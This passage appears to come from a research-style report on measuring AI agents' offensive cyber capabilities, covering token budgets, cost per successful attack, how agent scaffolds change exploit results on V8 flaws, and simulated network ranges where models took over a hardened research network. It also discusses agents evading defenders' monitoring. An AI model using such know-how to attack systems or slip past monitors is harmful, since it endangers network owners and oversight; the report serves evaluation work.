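where y is the success rate in percent. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth.

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 46% with 50 million, which is the cap. Between those budgets, its success rate rises at about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (6 / log₁₀ 2), so it has not levelled off. If that rate continued, the model would solve 52% of tasks with 100 million tokens and 66% with 500 million. Reporting its capability as 46% would be wrong, but "at least 46%" would be fine.

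By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) seems to have reached its limit early, and Mythos Preview (the newest) had already completed most of the steps.

The threshold for calling a curve flat is very strict, though. A slope of 1 means a gain of only 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling. With five runs on each of 71 CTFs, each success adds 0.28 points, so two late successes in 355 runs are enough to count as continued growth. The result for the ten models therefore shows that their curves were still rising, but they may have had little left to gain.

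A small test can make the success rate look flat when it is still rising with budget. With ten tasks and five runs of each, one run is worth 2 percentage points, so the slope measured over the last doubling of the budget is either zero or at least 6.6 points per tenfold increase. If the true slope were 5 points, that doubling would still produce no new successes almost half the time. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of new successes in that doubling next to the slope.

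A curve can also go flat because the agents stopped working. On SWE-Bench Pro, the software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found that only 8% of runs without a success signal used up their 30 million tokens. The rest ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, the command-line benchmark, 34% ran out of tokens and the curves were still rising. When hardly any runs reach the cap, raising it can't change much, and the flat curve doesn't show what a more persistent agent would do. *When Agents Slow Down* avoids this problem by resuming any session that ends early, from where the agent left off, until it has used its 100 million tokens.

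AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would set by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing.

### What a success costs

An evaluator can also ask what budget makes economic sense for an attacker. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For a single task, METR describes the same idea as the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If attempts are independent, this is what an attacker would spend on average by retrying until one succeeded.

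In this hypothetical example, ten runs attempt one task at $1 per million tokens. Five succeed, after 8, 12, 15, 18 and 45 million tokens, and the other five never do.

| Budget per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | $50 | No successes |
| 10 million | 1 | $98 | $98 |
| 20 million | 4 | $173 | $43 |
| 50 million | 5 | $348 | $70 |
| 100 million | 5 | $598 | $120 |

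The attacker's cost is lowest at an intermediate budget, here 20 million tokens. With a smaller budget, the attacker pays for runs that end before making useful progress, while with a very large one, most of the money goes to continuing runs that went wrong much earlier. AISI and Irregular both found a similar dip in cost on their difficult challenges.

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the dip in cost to estimate capability without overspending. That works for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a poor way to choose the token cap. The model in the example succeeds 40% of the time at 20 million tokens and 50% at 50 million. If no run on some other task succeeded before 45 million tokens, a cap of 20 million would give that task a score of zero. Evaluators also can't identify the dip until they have gone past it and seen the cost rise again.

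It makes more sense to run every trajectory to a high cap and then calculate the cost per success at each lower budget from the same data. The evaluator should do this separately for each task, because easy tasks supply most of the successes in a pooled figure, which makes it hard to see how much the hard ones cost. A criminal group with a few hundred dollars would care about the lowest cost, while the success rate at the highest budget matters more for a state that wants one particular network.

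### Where more tokens bring little

The case for very large budgets is much weaker outside cybersecurity. On five other benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets evaluators usually allow with larger ones of their own. Since some budgets grew far more than others, the last column gives each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the budget increase.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Tested budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
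|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, barely changed with a budget 625 times the usual one. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by almost nothing with an extra 14 million tokens per run. McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as having little headroom, but its small gain of 1.3 points came from a budget increase of only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench's gain was nearly as large as FrontierMath's, although an estimate from such a short stretch of the curve is rough.

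METR also found evidence against the need for large budgets. In February it measured the software time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, first with 8 million tokens per task and then with 32 million, because the first curve hadn't clearly levelled off. In this preliminary measurement, the horizon barely changed. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that the score from a single AI attempt typically plateaus on a logarithmic time scale, and that more, shorter attempts could have kept the score rising.

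Yet Opus 4.5 was one of the ten models still improving on AISI's CTFs at 50 million tokens. The tasks and scaffolds were different, and the stopping rules may also have mattered, because an agent that submits its work after 6 million tokens doesn't use the other 26 million. AISI's agents learned whether they had completed the task. METR describes one run in which Opus 4.5 realised that its solution wasn't very good but submitted it instead of trying another approach, and thinks that prompting agents not to give up early could help moderately.

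The dispute is only about large budgets. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so a cap of one million would be too low for those benchmarks too.

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps where agents can check their own work. This fits HealthBench well, but not Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and still gained 8 points without a success signal (15 with one). It doesn't fit SWE-Bench Pro either, since the agents there could run code freely.

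Whether a larger budget helps probably depends on whether the agent can see that it hasn't finished. A coding agent has no reason to continue once all its own tests pass, while an agent that hasn't found the flag can use another million tokens to keep trying. If this is right, offensive tasks are among the worst places to cut the budget, and results from ordinary programming are weak grounds for doing so.

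### Budgets of 100 million tokens and more

For CTFs, 50 million tokens now looks like a minimum. In AISI's July results, the latest models scored higher with 100 million or more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on whole networks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no overall plateau. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. In May, AISI wrote that performance on its ranges would likely keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

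The largest budget in this literature is from a software benchmark. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, developed by the research group Epoch AI. AISI reports that the model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

A cap that was high enough for one generation of models can be too low for the next. The models in AISI's budget studies date from April 2026 or earlier. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. If a curve flattened at a certain budget for GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator can't assume it will flatten at the same budget for its successors.

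Evaluators will also need longer tasks, because the best models already solve nearly all of the longest ones in AISI's suite. If AISI's exponents hold for a task that takes an expert 40 hours, that task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A cyber suite with tasks that long would need a token cap high enough to allow for this, or results on its longest tasks would reflect only the evaluator's budget.

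## How much the choice of agent software matters

Two evaluators can give a model the same tasks and token budget and still report different scores because they run it in different scaffolds. In 2024 METR tried to measure how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, the software around it. It started with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, in a basic scaffold that could run commands and Python code. It then ran two later versions of GPT-4 in the same scaffold. Finally, it kept the newest version and improved the scaffold in three steps: a better format for calling tools, more tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every turn.

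METR ran the agents on 195 tasks with up to 500,000 tokens each, by which point their scores had levelled off. OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's work on the scaffold raised it to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The 30% and 38% scores each have a margin of error of six points, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. Moving METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 helped about as much as the post-training did.

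METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once a developer has trained the model competently for this kind of work, but it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. The researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and they left out many obvious techniques. Only two of the 195 tasks were about cybersecurity. Developers probably train their models harder on ordinary office and coding work than on attacks, so a scaffold could help more with offensive tasks.

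A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. METR tried two open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model.

### Whether commercial coding agents do better

Companies have since put a lot of work into coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with ReAct and Triframe, the two general scaffolds METR normally uses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has the model propose and rate several actions before it takes one.

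METR found that the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex did no better than the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. It recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of its data. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly the 50% expected if the scaffold made no difference. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Earlier tests with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

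One likely reason is that people supervise these products as they work, while METR's agents run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. On a task that allowed a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it by testing every model in its own, probably inferior, software. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both products, which answers the factual complaint, but there is better evidence for the general point that the choice of software matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) reports that Opus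 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, although the same model gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's test.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If a = 1 in the time-horizon formula from the previous section, a rise from 45.9% to 55.4% corresponds to a horizon about 46% longer. METR concedes in its reply that its confidence intervals are large, so it could have missed a gain of that size. METR had also inspected the runs and repaired faults in its set-up, such as a scorer that rejected correct answers because of stray spaces. A commercial product would have more room to improve on a scaffold that had been checked less carefully.

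Other studies of ordinary tasks report much larger effects. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed prompt, budget and workspace, the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a leaderboard on which a single model's score varied by nearly 48 points.

Spreads like these include bad scaffolds as well as good ones, so they mostly measure how much a poor choice can lower a score. An evaluator who already has a competent scaffold needs to know how much a better one would add. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that vendors' own scaffolds beat the best open-source ones by 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. It also finds that more complex scaffolds aren't reliably better. For example, GPT-4o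 scored 23.2% on software tasks with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, which is deliberately simple.

The gap can be wider in security work. On Cybench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 28 points higher in the system that He and colleagues built for security tasks than in the general-purpose OpenHands, although both could run code. However, teams usually put more work into their own scaffold than into the one they compare it with, so the 28-point difference may partly reflect that effort.

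### Three versions of the same exploit test

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) directly measured how the scaffold affects offensive work. Their benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each agent gets the patch that fixed a flaw and tries to exploit the unpatched version. The grader records how far each attempt got, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice, instead of marking it pass or fail.

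Lee and Brumley tested up to three versions, which they call arms:

- In the primary arm, every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, with the same prompt and tools and no management of the history.
- In the coaching arm, the scaffold also sends reminders during the run, for instance asking a model that stops early to continue.
- In the vendor arm, the developer's own agent software replaces the minimal scaffold. Lee and Brumley ran this arm only for GPT-5.5, in Codex.

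Each model had three runs per flaw, and a flaw counts towards a stage if any run reached it. The table gives the number of flaws out of 41, first without reminders and then with them. V8 confines its memory to a sandbox, and the middle column counts the flaws that gave the agent some control inside it.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
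| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 / 38 | 35 / 37 | 18 / 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 / 32 | 13 / 22 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 11 | 16 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 / 27 | 12 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 / 16 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 / 21 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

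Reminders raised GPT-5.5's count in the middle column from 13 flaws to 22 but made almost no difference to the Claude models. Mythos Preview's drop from 18 to 16 in the last column could easily be chance, because an agent that exploits a given flaw in a third of its runs will fail three times in a row 30% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse with reminders, but its connection to Google's service also failed about three times as often in that condition, which cut runs short. It reached the flawed code for only 29 flaws, down from 40, even though doing so takes little more than reading the patch. Some of the decline was therefore probably caused by the connection failures rather than the reminders.

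The choice of arm changes which model looks stronger. In the primary arm, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 16 on control inside the sandbox and GPT-5.5 scores 13. With reminders, GPT-5.5 scores 22, higher than Gemini in either arm. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study outside cybersecurity that covered 66 combinations of model and scaffold and also found that rankings reversed.

Codex had about the same effect on GPT-5.5 as the reminders. With Codex, the model triggered 31 flaws, gained some control inside the sandbox on 20, and ran its own code on one. This was the only time a publicly available model ran its own code in any arm. Lee and Brumley call the improvement from Codex "real but small" because at the top of the scale it adds one capability on one flaw, whereas Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 without a vendor's scaffold.

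This fairly describes the top of the scale, but whether the choice of agent software matters also depends on where a developer sets the threshold. Suppose a safety policy required extra safeguards once a model gained control inside the sandbox on 40% of the flaws. GPT-5.5 would be below that threshold in the primary arm, at 32%, but above it in Codex, at 49%.

Codex was also cheaper, averaging $10 per run compared with $51 for the minimal scaffold in the primary arm. Lee and Brumley gave each arm three runs per flaw, but for the price of three runs in the minimal scaffold, an attacker could buy about 15 in Codex. The benefit of Codex at equal cost is therefore probably larger than in the published comparison. Lee and Brumley didn't run the other eight models in their developers' software, so there are no such figures for them.

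These differences now bear on official assessments, since UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3 with other models in July 2026.

### Why ExploitBench limits turns and not tokens

Lee and Brumley stop each run after 300 turns and record its tokens, time and cost without limiting them. They argue that limiting these would make the results depend on things unrelated to skill. Tokens per turn varied roughly threefold among the models they tested, so a token cap would penalise those that reason at length. A cost cap would penalise models with expensive providers, and a time limit would penalise models with slow ones. In ExploitGym, a similar benchmark with a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others.

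A cap on turns avoids these problems, but the amount of work in a turn varies. Lee and Brumley treat a turn as the same unit of effort for every model, although a model that writes three times as much as another before each action does more computation in its 300 turns. A model can also do more in a turn by running a long script instead of a single command. Turns are even harder to compare between scaffolds, because software such as Claude Code can start helper agents, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count their actions.

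Runs with the same turn limit can also differ greatly in cost. A Mythos Preview run cost $204 on average, about 265 times as much as a MiniMax M2.7 run at $0.77. Turn limits suit comparisons of what models can do in the same number of steps. Claims about what an attacker could do on a fixed budget also require cost or token figures, and Lee and Brumley published the costs.

They doubt that a higher cap would have changed their main result. The weaker models' runs stalled at many different points and did not cluster at 300 turns, and Mythos Preview succeeded under the same cap.

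### Gains that nobody can divide

ExploitBench ran the same models in more than one arm, so it could separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Most evidence of progress in offensive AI lacks such a comparison. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports success rates on private, expert-written challenges. On the hard ones, which can require an agent to chain several flaws or reverse-engineer an undocumented protocol, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Because the challenges are private, models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

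Irregular kept the tasks fixed but changed the scaffolds. Each point on its curve averages the results of the strongest models of the time, run in the scaffolds Irregular was then using. Irregular attributes the jump to better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolds and tools.

To divide the credit, someone would have to run the old models in the new scaffold and the new models in the old one. Even that might not give a single answer. Suppose, with invented figures for the two missing combinations, that the results were:

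| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | 5% |
| New model | 15% | 60% |

Suppose that changing both the model and the scaffold adds 60 points to a score. If the model changes first, it adds 15 points and the scaffold then adds 45. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 5 points and the model then adds 55. Both accounts are correct, because 40 of the 60 points appear only when both have changed. Tests on Cybench by He and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice, since the OpenHands scaffold helped the strongest model far more than the weakest.

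AISI likewise could not tell how much of the gains from larger budgets came from the scaffold and how much from the model. This may not matter much for a new model awaiting release, since an attacker would have both. It matters more for models that are already public. If the old model in the example had scored 40% in the new scaffold, it would have become dangerous without being retrained, even though it had passed its safety test at 0%. Developers can check for this by retesting older models whenever they adopt a better scaffold. This is especially useful for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

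### How to test a scaffold fairly

An evaluator who wants a model's best performance has to try different prompts, tools and scaffolds, and each trial is an experiment that can go wrong. In July 2025 AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of its rules for such work. Researchers choose a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot. They look for gross failures and fix them, keep test material out of the development work, and report what didn't help as well as what did. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

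A score of 60% in a new scaffold means little without a baseline, which is the same model's score in the old scaffold on the same tasks. Everything else should stay the same, including the token budget. Otherwise, the measured effect of the scaffold will include the effect of any increase in budget.

Keeping development tasks separate from test tasks prevents luck from inflating a scaffold's reported score. Suppose an evaluator tries five scaffolds on 20 tasks, one run each, and all five have a true success rate of 50%. If their results vary independently, the best score will average about 63%, which overstates the true rate by about 13 points. Running the top-scoring scaffold on new tasks removes this bias.

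*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the British and American governments. It recommends that evaluators use three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks to explore by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents but says its practices apply to many of them.

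Those proportions are awkward for cyber tests, which tend to be small. In a suite of 71 CTFs like AISI's, the final set would hold only 14 to 21 tasks. With one run per task and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be plus or minus 21 to 26 percentage points, too wide to detect even the effect of Codex on ExploitBench. The Network says the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage. An evaluator with few tasks should probably tune on fewer of them and keep most for the final test.

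METR does something like this when it measures models' time horizons. It picks a scaffold for each new model, uses a small development set to fix obvious faults, then runs the model six times on every task in a larger test set.

Evaluators also need to put comparable effort into each model. In its 2024 study, METR developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and warns that this may have exaggerated the gap between the two. In preliminary measurements for its 2026 comparison, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would have favoured one of them. An evaluator can try the same list of scaffolds on every model, or spend the same number of working days on each, and then use each model's best result.

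Tuning has no natural end, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop. Without one, a developer who hopes for a low score can stop early, and a researcher who hopes for a striking one can continue for months. Under the rule METR proposes in its elicitation guidelines, the evaluator sorts the failures on the development set by cause and first fixes all those that don't reflect a lack of ability. Tuning can stop once the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

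METR's guidelines also have evaluators compare scores on the development and test sets, since a much higher development score may mean that they fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. Running the whole procedure on a well-understood model should give a score in the expected range. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation under them when it wrote them.

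A second team's attempt is probably the most valuable of these checks, because it is the only one that tests whether a low score reflects the model's limits. Evaluators can't know what they overlooked, but another team with different habits may find it quickly.

### One standard scaffold or the best available

A standard scaffold makes scores comparable. If an evaluator changes the scaffold with every new model, a rising trend may reflect better software as much as better models, which is the problem with Irregular's curve. If each developer uses its own scaffold, the scores also depend on how well its engineers build agents. Lee and Brumley base their headline measure on the minimal scaffold because some models follow mid-run reminders and others ignore them, so a score with reminders would mix skill at exploitation with willingness to follow instructions.

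Running all models in the same scaffold doesn't treat them equally. A minimal scaffold may suit one model and hold back another, as the change of order between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests. Lee and Brumley attribute differences between models in the primary arm to the models and not the scaffold, which is true only in the sense that the scaffold didn't vary. A standard scaffold is better for tracking one developer's models over time than for ranking models from different developers, though it can become outdated if newer models work differently.

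Using the best available scaffold avoids understating the danger, because attackers have no reason to use an evaluator's standard software. In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators to use whichever version of the model and scaffold performs best. The International Network says evaluators should always grade the same way, but may need different prompts and settings for different models when they want to know what a model is capable of.

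The main objection is that the best scaffold keeps changing. Results are hard to reproduce when a vendor updates its software every week, and outsiders may be unable to check a private scaffold. METR's results, which cover general software tasks with models from 2025 or earlier, also suggest that once an evaluator has a decent scaffold, searching for a better one may gain little. On ExploitBench, though, Codex raised GPT-5.5's count in the middle of the scale from 13 flaws to 20, so an evaluator can't assume that a decent scaffold is good enough for offensive work.

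Evaluators can run both a standard scaffold and a second one, as Lee and Brumley did for GPT-5.5. AISI's runs were cheap enough that a second scaffold would add little to a frontier developer's costs beyond the engineers' time. Evaluators can then use the standard scaffold's scores to track the trend, and the higher of the two scores to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If they can run only one scaffold for a release decision, it should be the strongest one available to the attacker in question. For a novice, that is a commercial agent as sold, even if METR found it no better than a simple loop, because that is what the novice will use.

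Attackers can also switch scaffolds when one fails. In the CyberGym study, the four agents together solved far more tasks than the best one did alone. An evaluator who reports the best scaffold's average may therefore understate what an attacker could do by trying several. Counting a task as solved if any scaffold solved it would give a closer estimate, provided the evaluator treats the runs with different scaffolds as repeated attempts.

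## Testing on whole simulated networks

A model can do well on every kind of isolated task, in the best scaffold available, and still fail to carry out an attack. Most of the tests described so far give the agent one target and one flaw. Someone who breaks into a company has to move from one machine to the next, keep track of what they found on each, and notice when an earlier step worked less well than it seemed to.

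Small error rates compound over a long attack. If an agent has the same chance p of getting each of n steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes with probability p^n. At 90% per step, it would finish a 32-step attack only 3% of the time. A second agent that notices each failure and can retry the step once, with the same chance of success, would complete each step 99% of the time and the whole attack 72% of the time. Both agents would score 90% on a test that counted only first attempts at single steps.

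Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark meant to capture this difference. Irregular finds that models often write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. The benchmark has three levels: a single skill, a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a full campaign with several possible routes. Irregular derives the scenarios from real incidents and rebuilds them in networks that no model has seen. It also records how runs fail, for instance when an agent loses track of the context or follows a plan that leads to a dead end.

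Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks conceal such failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". But a test that hides failures would overstate the risk, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. Isolated tasks can still understate risk because, as Irregular also points out, frontier models are close to solving them all. A much stronger model then gets almost the same score as its predecessor.

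### Steps, milestones and completions

Evaluators can give credit for partial progress on a cyber range. In The Last Ones, the agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones. McFadyen and colleagues treat each milestone like a submitted answer, so they can plot a capability curve even for a model that never finishes. If AISI had counted only completions, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero.

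The average number of steps completed is easy to misread. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Three of those attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Kimi K3, in the July comparison, averaged 17 and finished once. The steps also differ in difficulty, so an agent that completes 16 hasn't necessarily done half the work.

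Completions are the better measure of whether an attacker would get the data. But an attacker who stops at step 25 may already control several machines, and a criminal could sell that access. Evaluators who publish the step each run reached, as well as the number of completions, let readers judge both risks.

Range results also provide information that CTF results don't. In the same April tests, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTFs; a year earlier, no model could solve any. Readers couldn't have predicted from that figure that it would finish The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

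### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI published these results over eight months:

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
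| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The later of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints (versions of a model saved during development) completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one. But each made only ten attempts, and a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 37% of the time if their true success rates were equal. The later checkpoint's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement, since no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimate of what frontier models can do. A developer who tests one checkpoint and then keeps training can't assume that the result still holds at release.

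Zero Energy was a much harder test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the network's research section, and AISI gave it no guidance beyond that goal.

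In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for the agent to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so a failure there is harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The two Astra models' success showed that there was a way in, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures informative.

Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), citing AISI's technical paper, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and its median cost was $429. GPT-6 Astra's record is 11 of 11 rather than 12 of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped one run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).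 AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

An evaluator could easily have missed this result. A cap of 50 million tokens, which AISI used for its CTFs, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded. A 24-hour time limit would have done the same to GPT-6 Astra's runs. Money was hardly an obstacle, since 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, surely far less than five months of engineering. Developers and institutes that test frontier models are now limited more by a shortage of ranges that the models can't already solve than by money.

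The gap between the models on a whole network was hard to predict from isolated tasks. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, the scores were 100% and 85%. An evaluator with only these scores would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do somewhat worse on a whole network, but probably not to fail every time.

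According to AISI, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the services they faced, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and the individual challenges appear to have missed it. The behaviour depends heavily on execution feedback, since an experiment is useful only if the agent can see the result.

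Irregular also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI later reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the targets were different. But Irregular's result was not a reliable limit on what the model could do. OpenAI had been more cautious, rating both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. EconoTimes describes that threshold as the ability to turn high-level objectives into new, complete attacks on hardened targets. AISI said its results supported the rating.

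### What Zero Energy leaves open

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect public use. It also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

A configuration error in the range's router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines meant to block access. EconoTimes adds that neither model obtained login credentials from the error. The runs therefore show that the models could take over the research systems from an internal foothold, which real attackers often get by other means, such as a stolen password, but not that the models could have broken in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same foothold, the error can't fully explain the Astra models' success.

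The network was also easier to attack than a well-run one in other ways. Its systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the range's virtual machines. The network was small, with no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most companies accumulate. Those systems would probably have given the agents more ways in, so leaving them out may have made the range harder to attack.

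The range had no cloud services either, and AISI notes that a network without them is unusual today. Adding them could raise or lower the score, because the agents would face different defences and administrator mistakes. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The completion rates were already 100% and can't rise, but the models might well finish faster and more cheaply.

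All three models came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models on the range. Until it does, nobody will know whether the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is typical across developers.

### Networks that fight back

The most important omission from all three ranges is a defender who responds. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, which watches individual machines for suspicious activity, but no security team and no human or AI incident response. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had even fewer defenses.

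A defender could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack requires 20 actions that might attract attention, and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one and shutting the agent out. An agent that always succeeds on an undefended network would then succeed only 0.9^20, or 12%, of the time. Slow agents would be affected most, since a median run of 42.6 hours gives a security team almost two days to act.

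The noise in AISI's existing runs is a poor guide to how often defenders would catch an agent, because the agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts and so had no reason to avoid them. An agent told that it was being monitored might work more quietly. Irregular's tests hint at how well GPT-6 Astra would do this. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so whatever improved so much between the two models did not include evasion. The gap between them might be smaller on a defended network than on Zero Energy.

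Sperisen and colleagues at RAND argue that evaluations now have to include active defenders, because passive targets have become too easy for agents. They concede that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that fails against an excellent security team might succeed against an average one. Laboratories that hired different teams couldn't compare scores, and one that hired a very strong team could make its model look safe.

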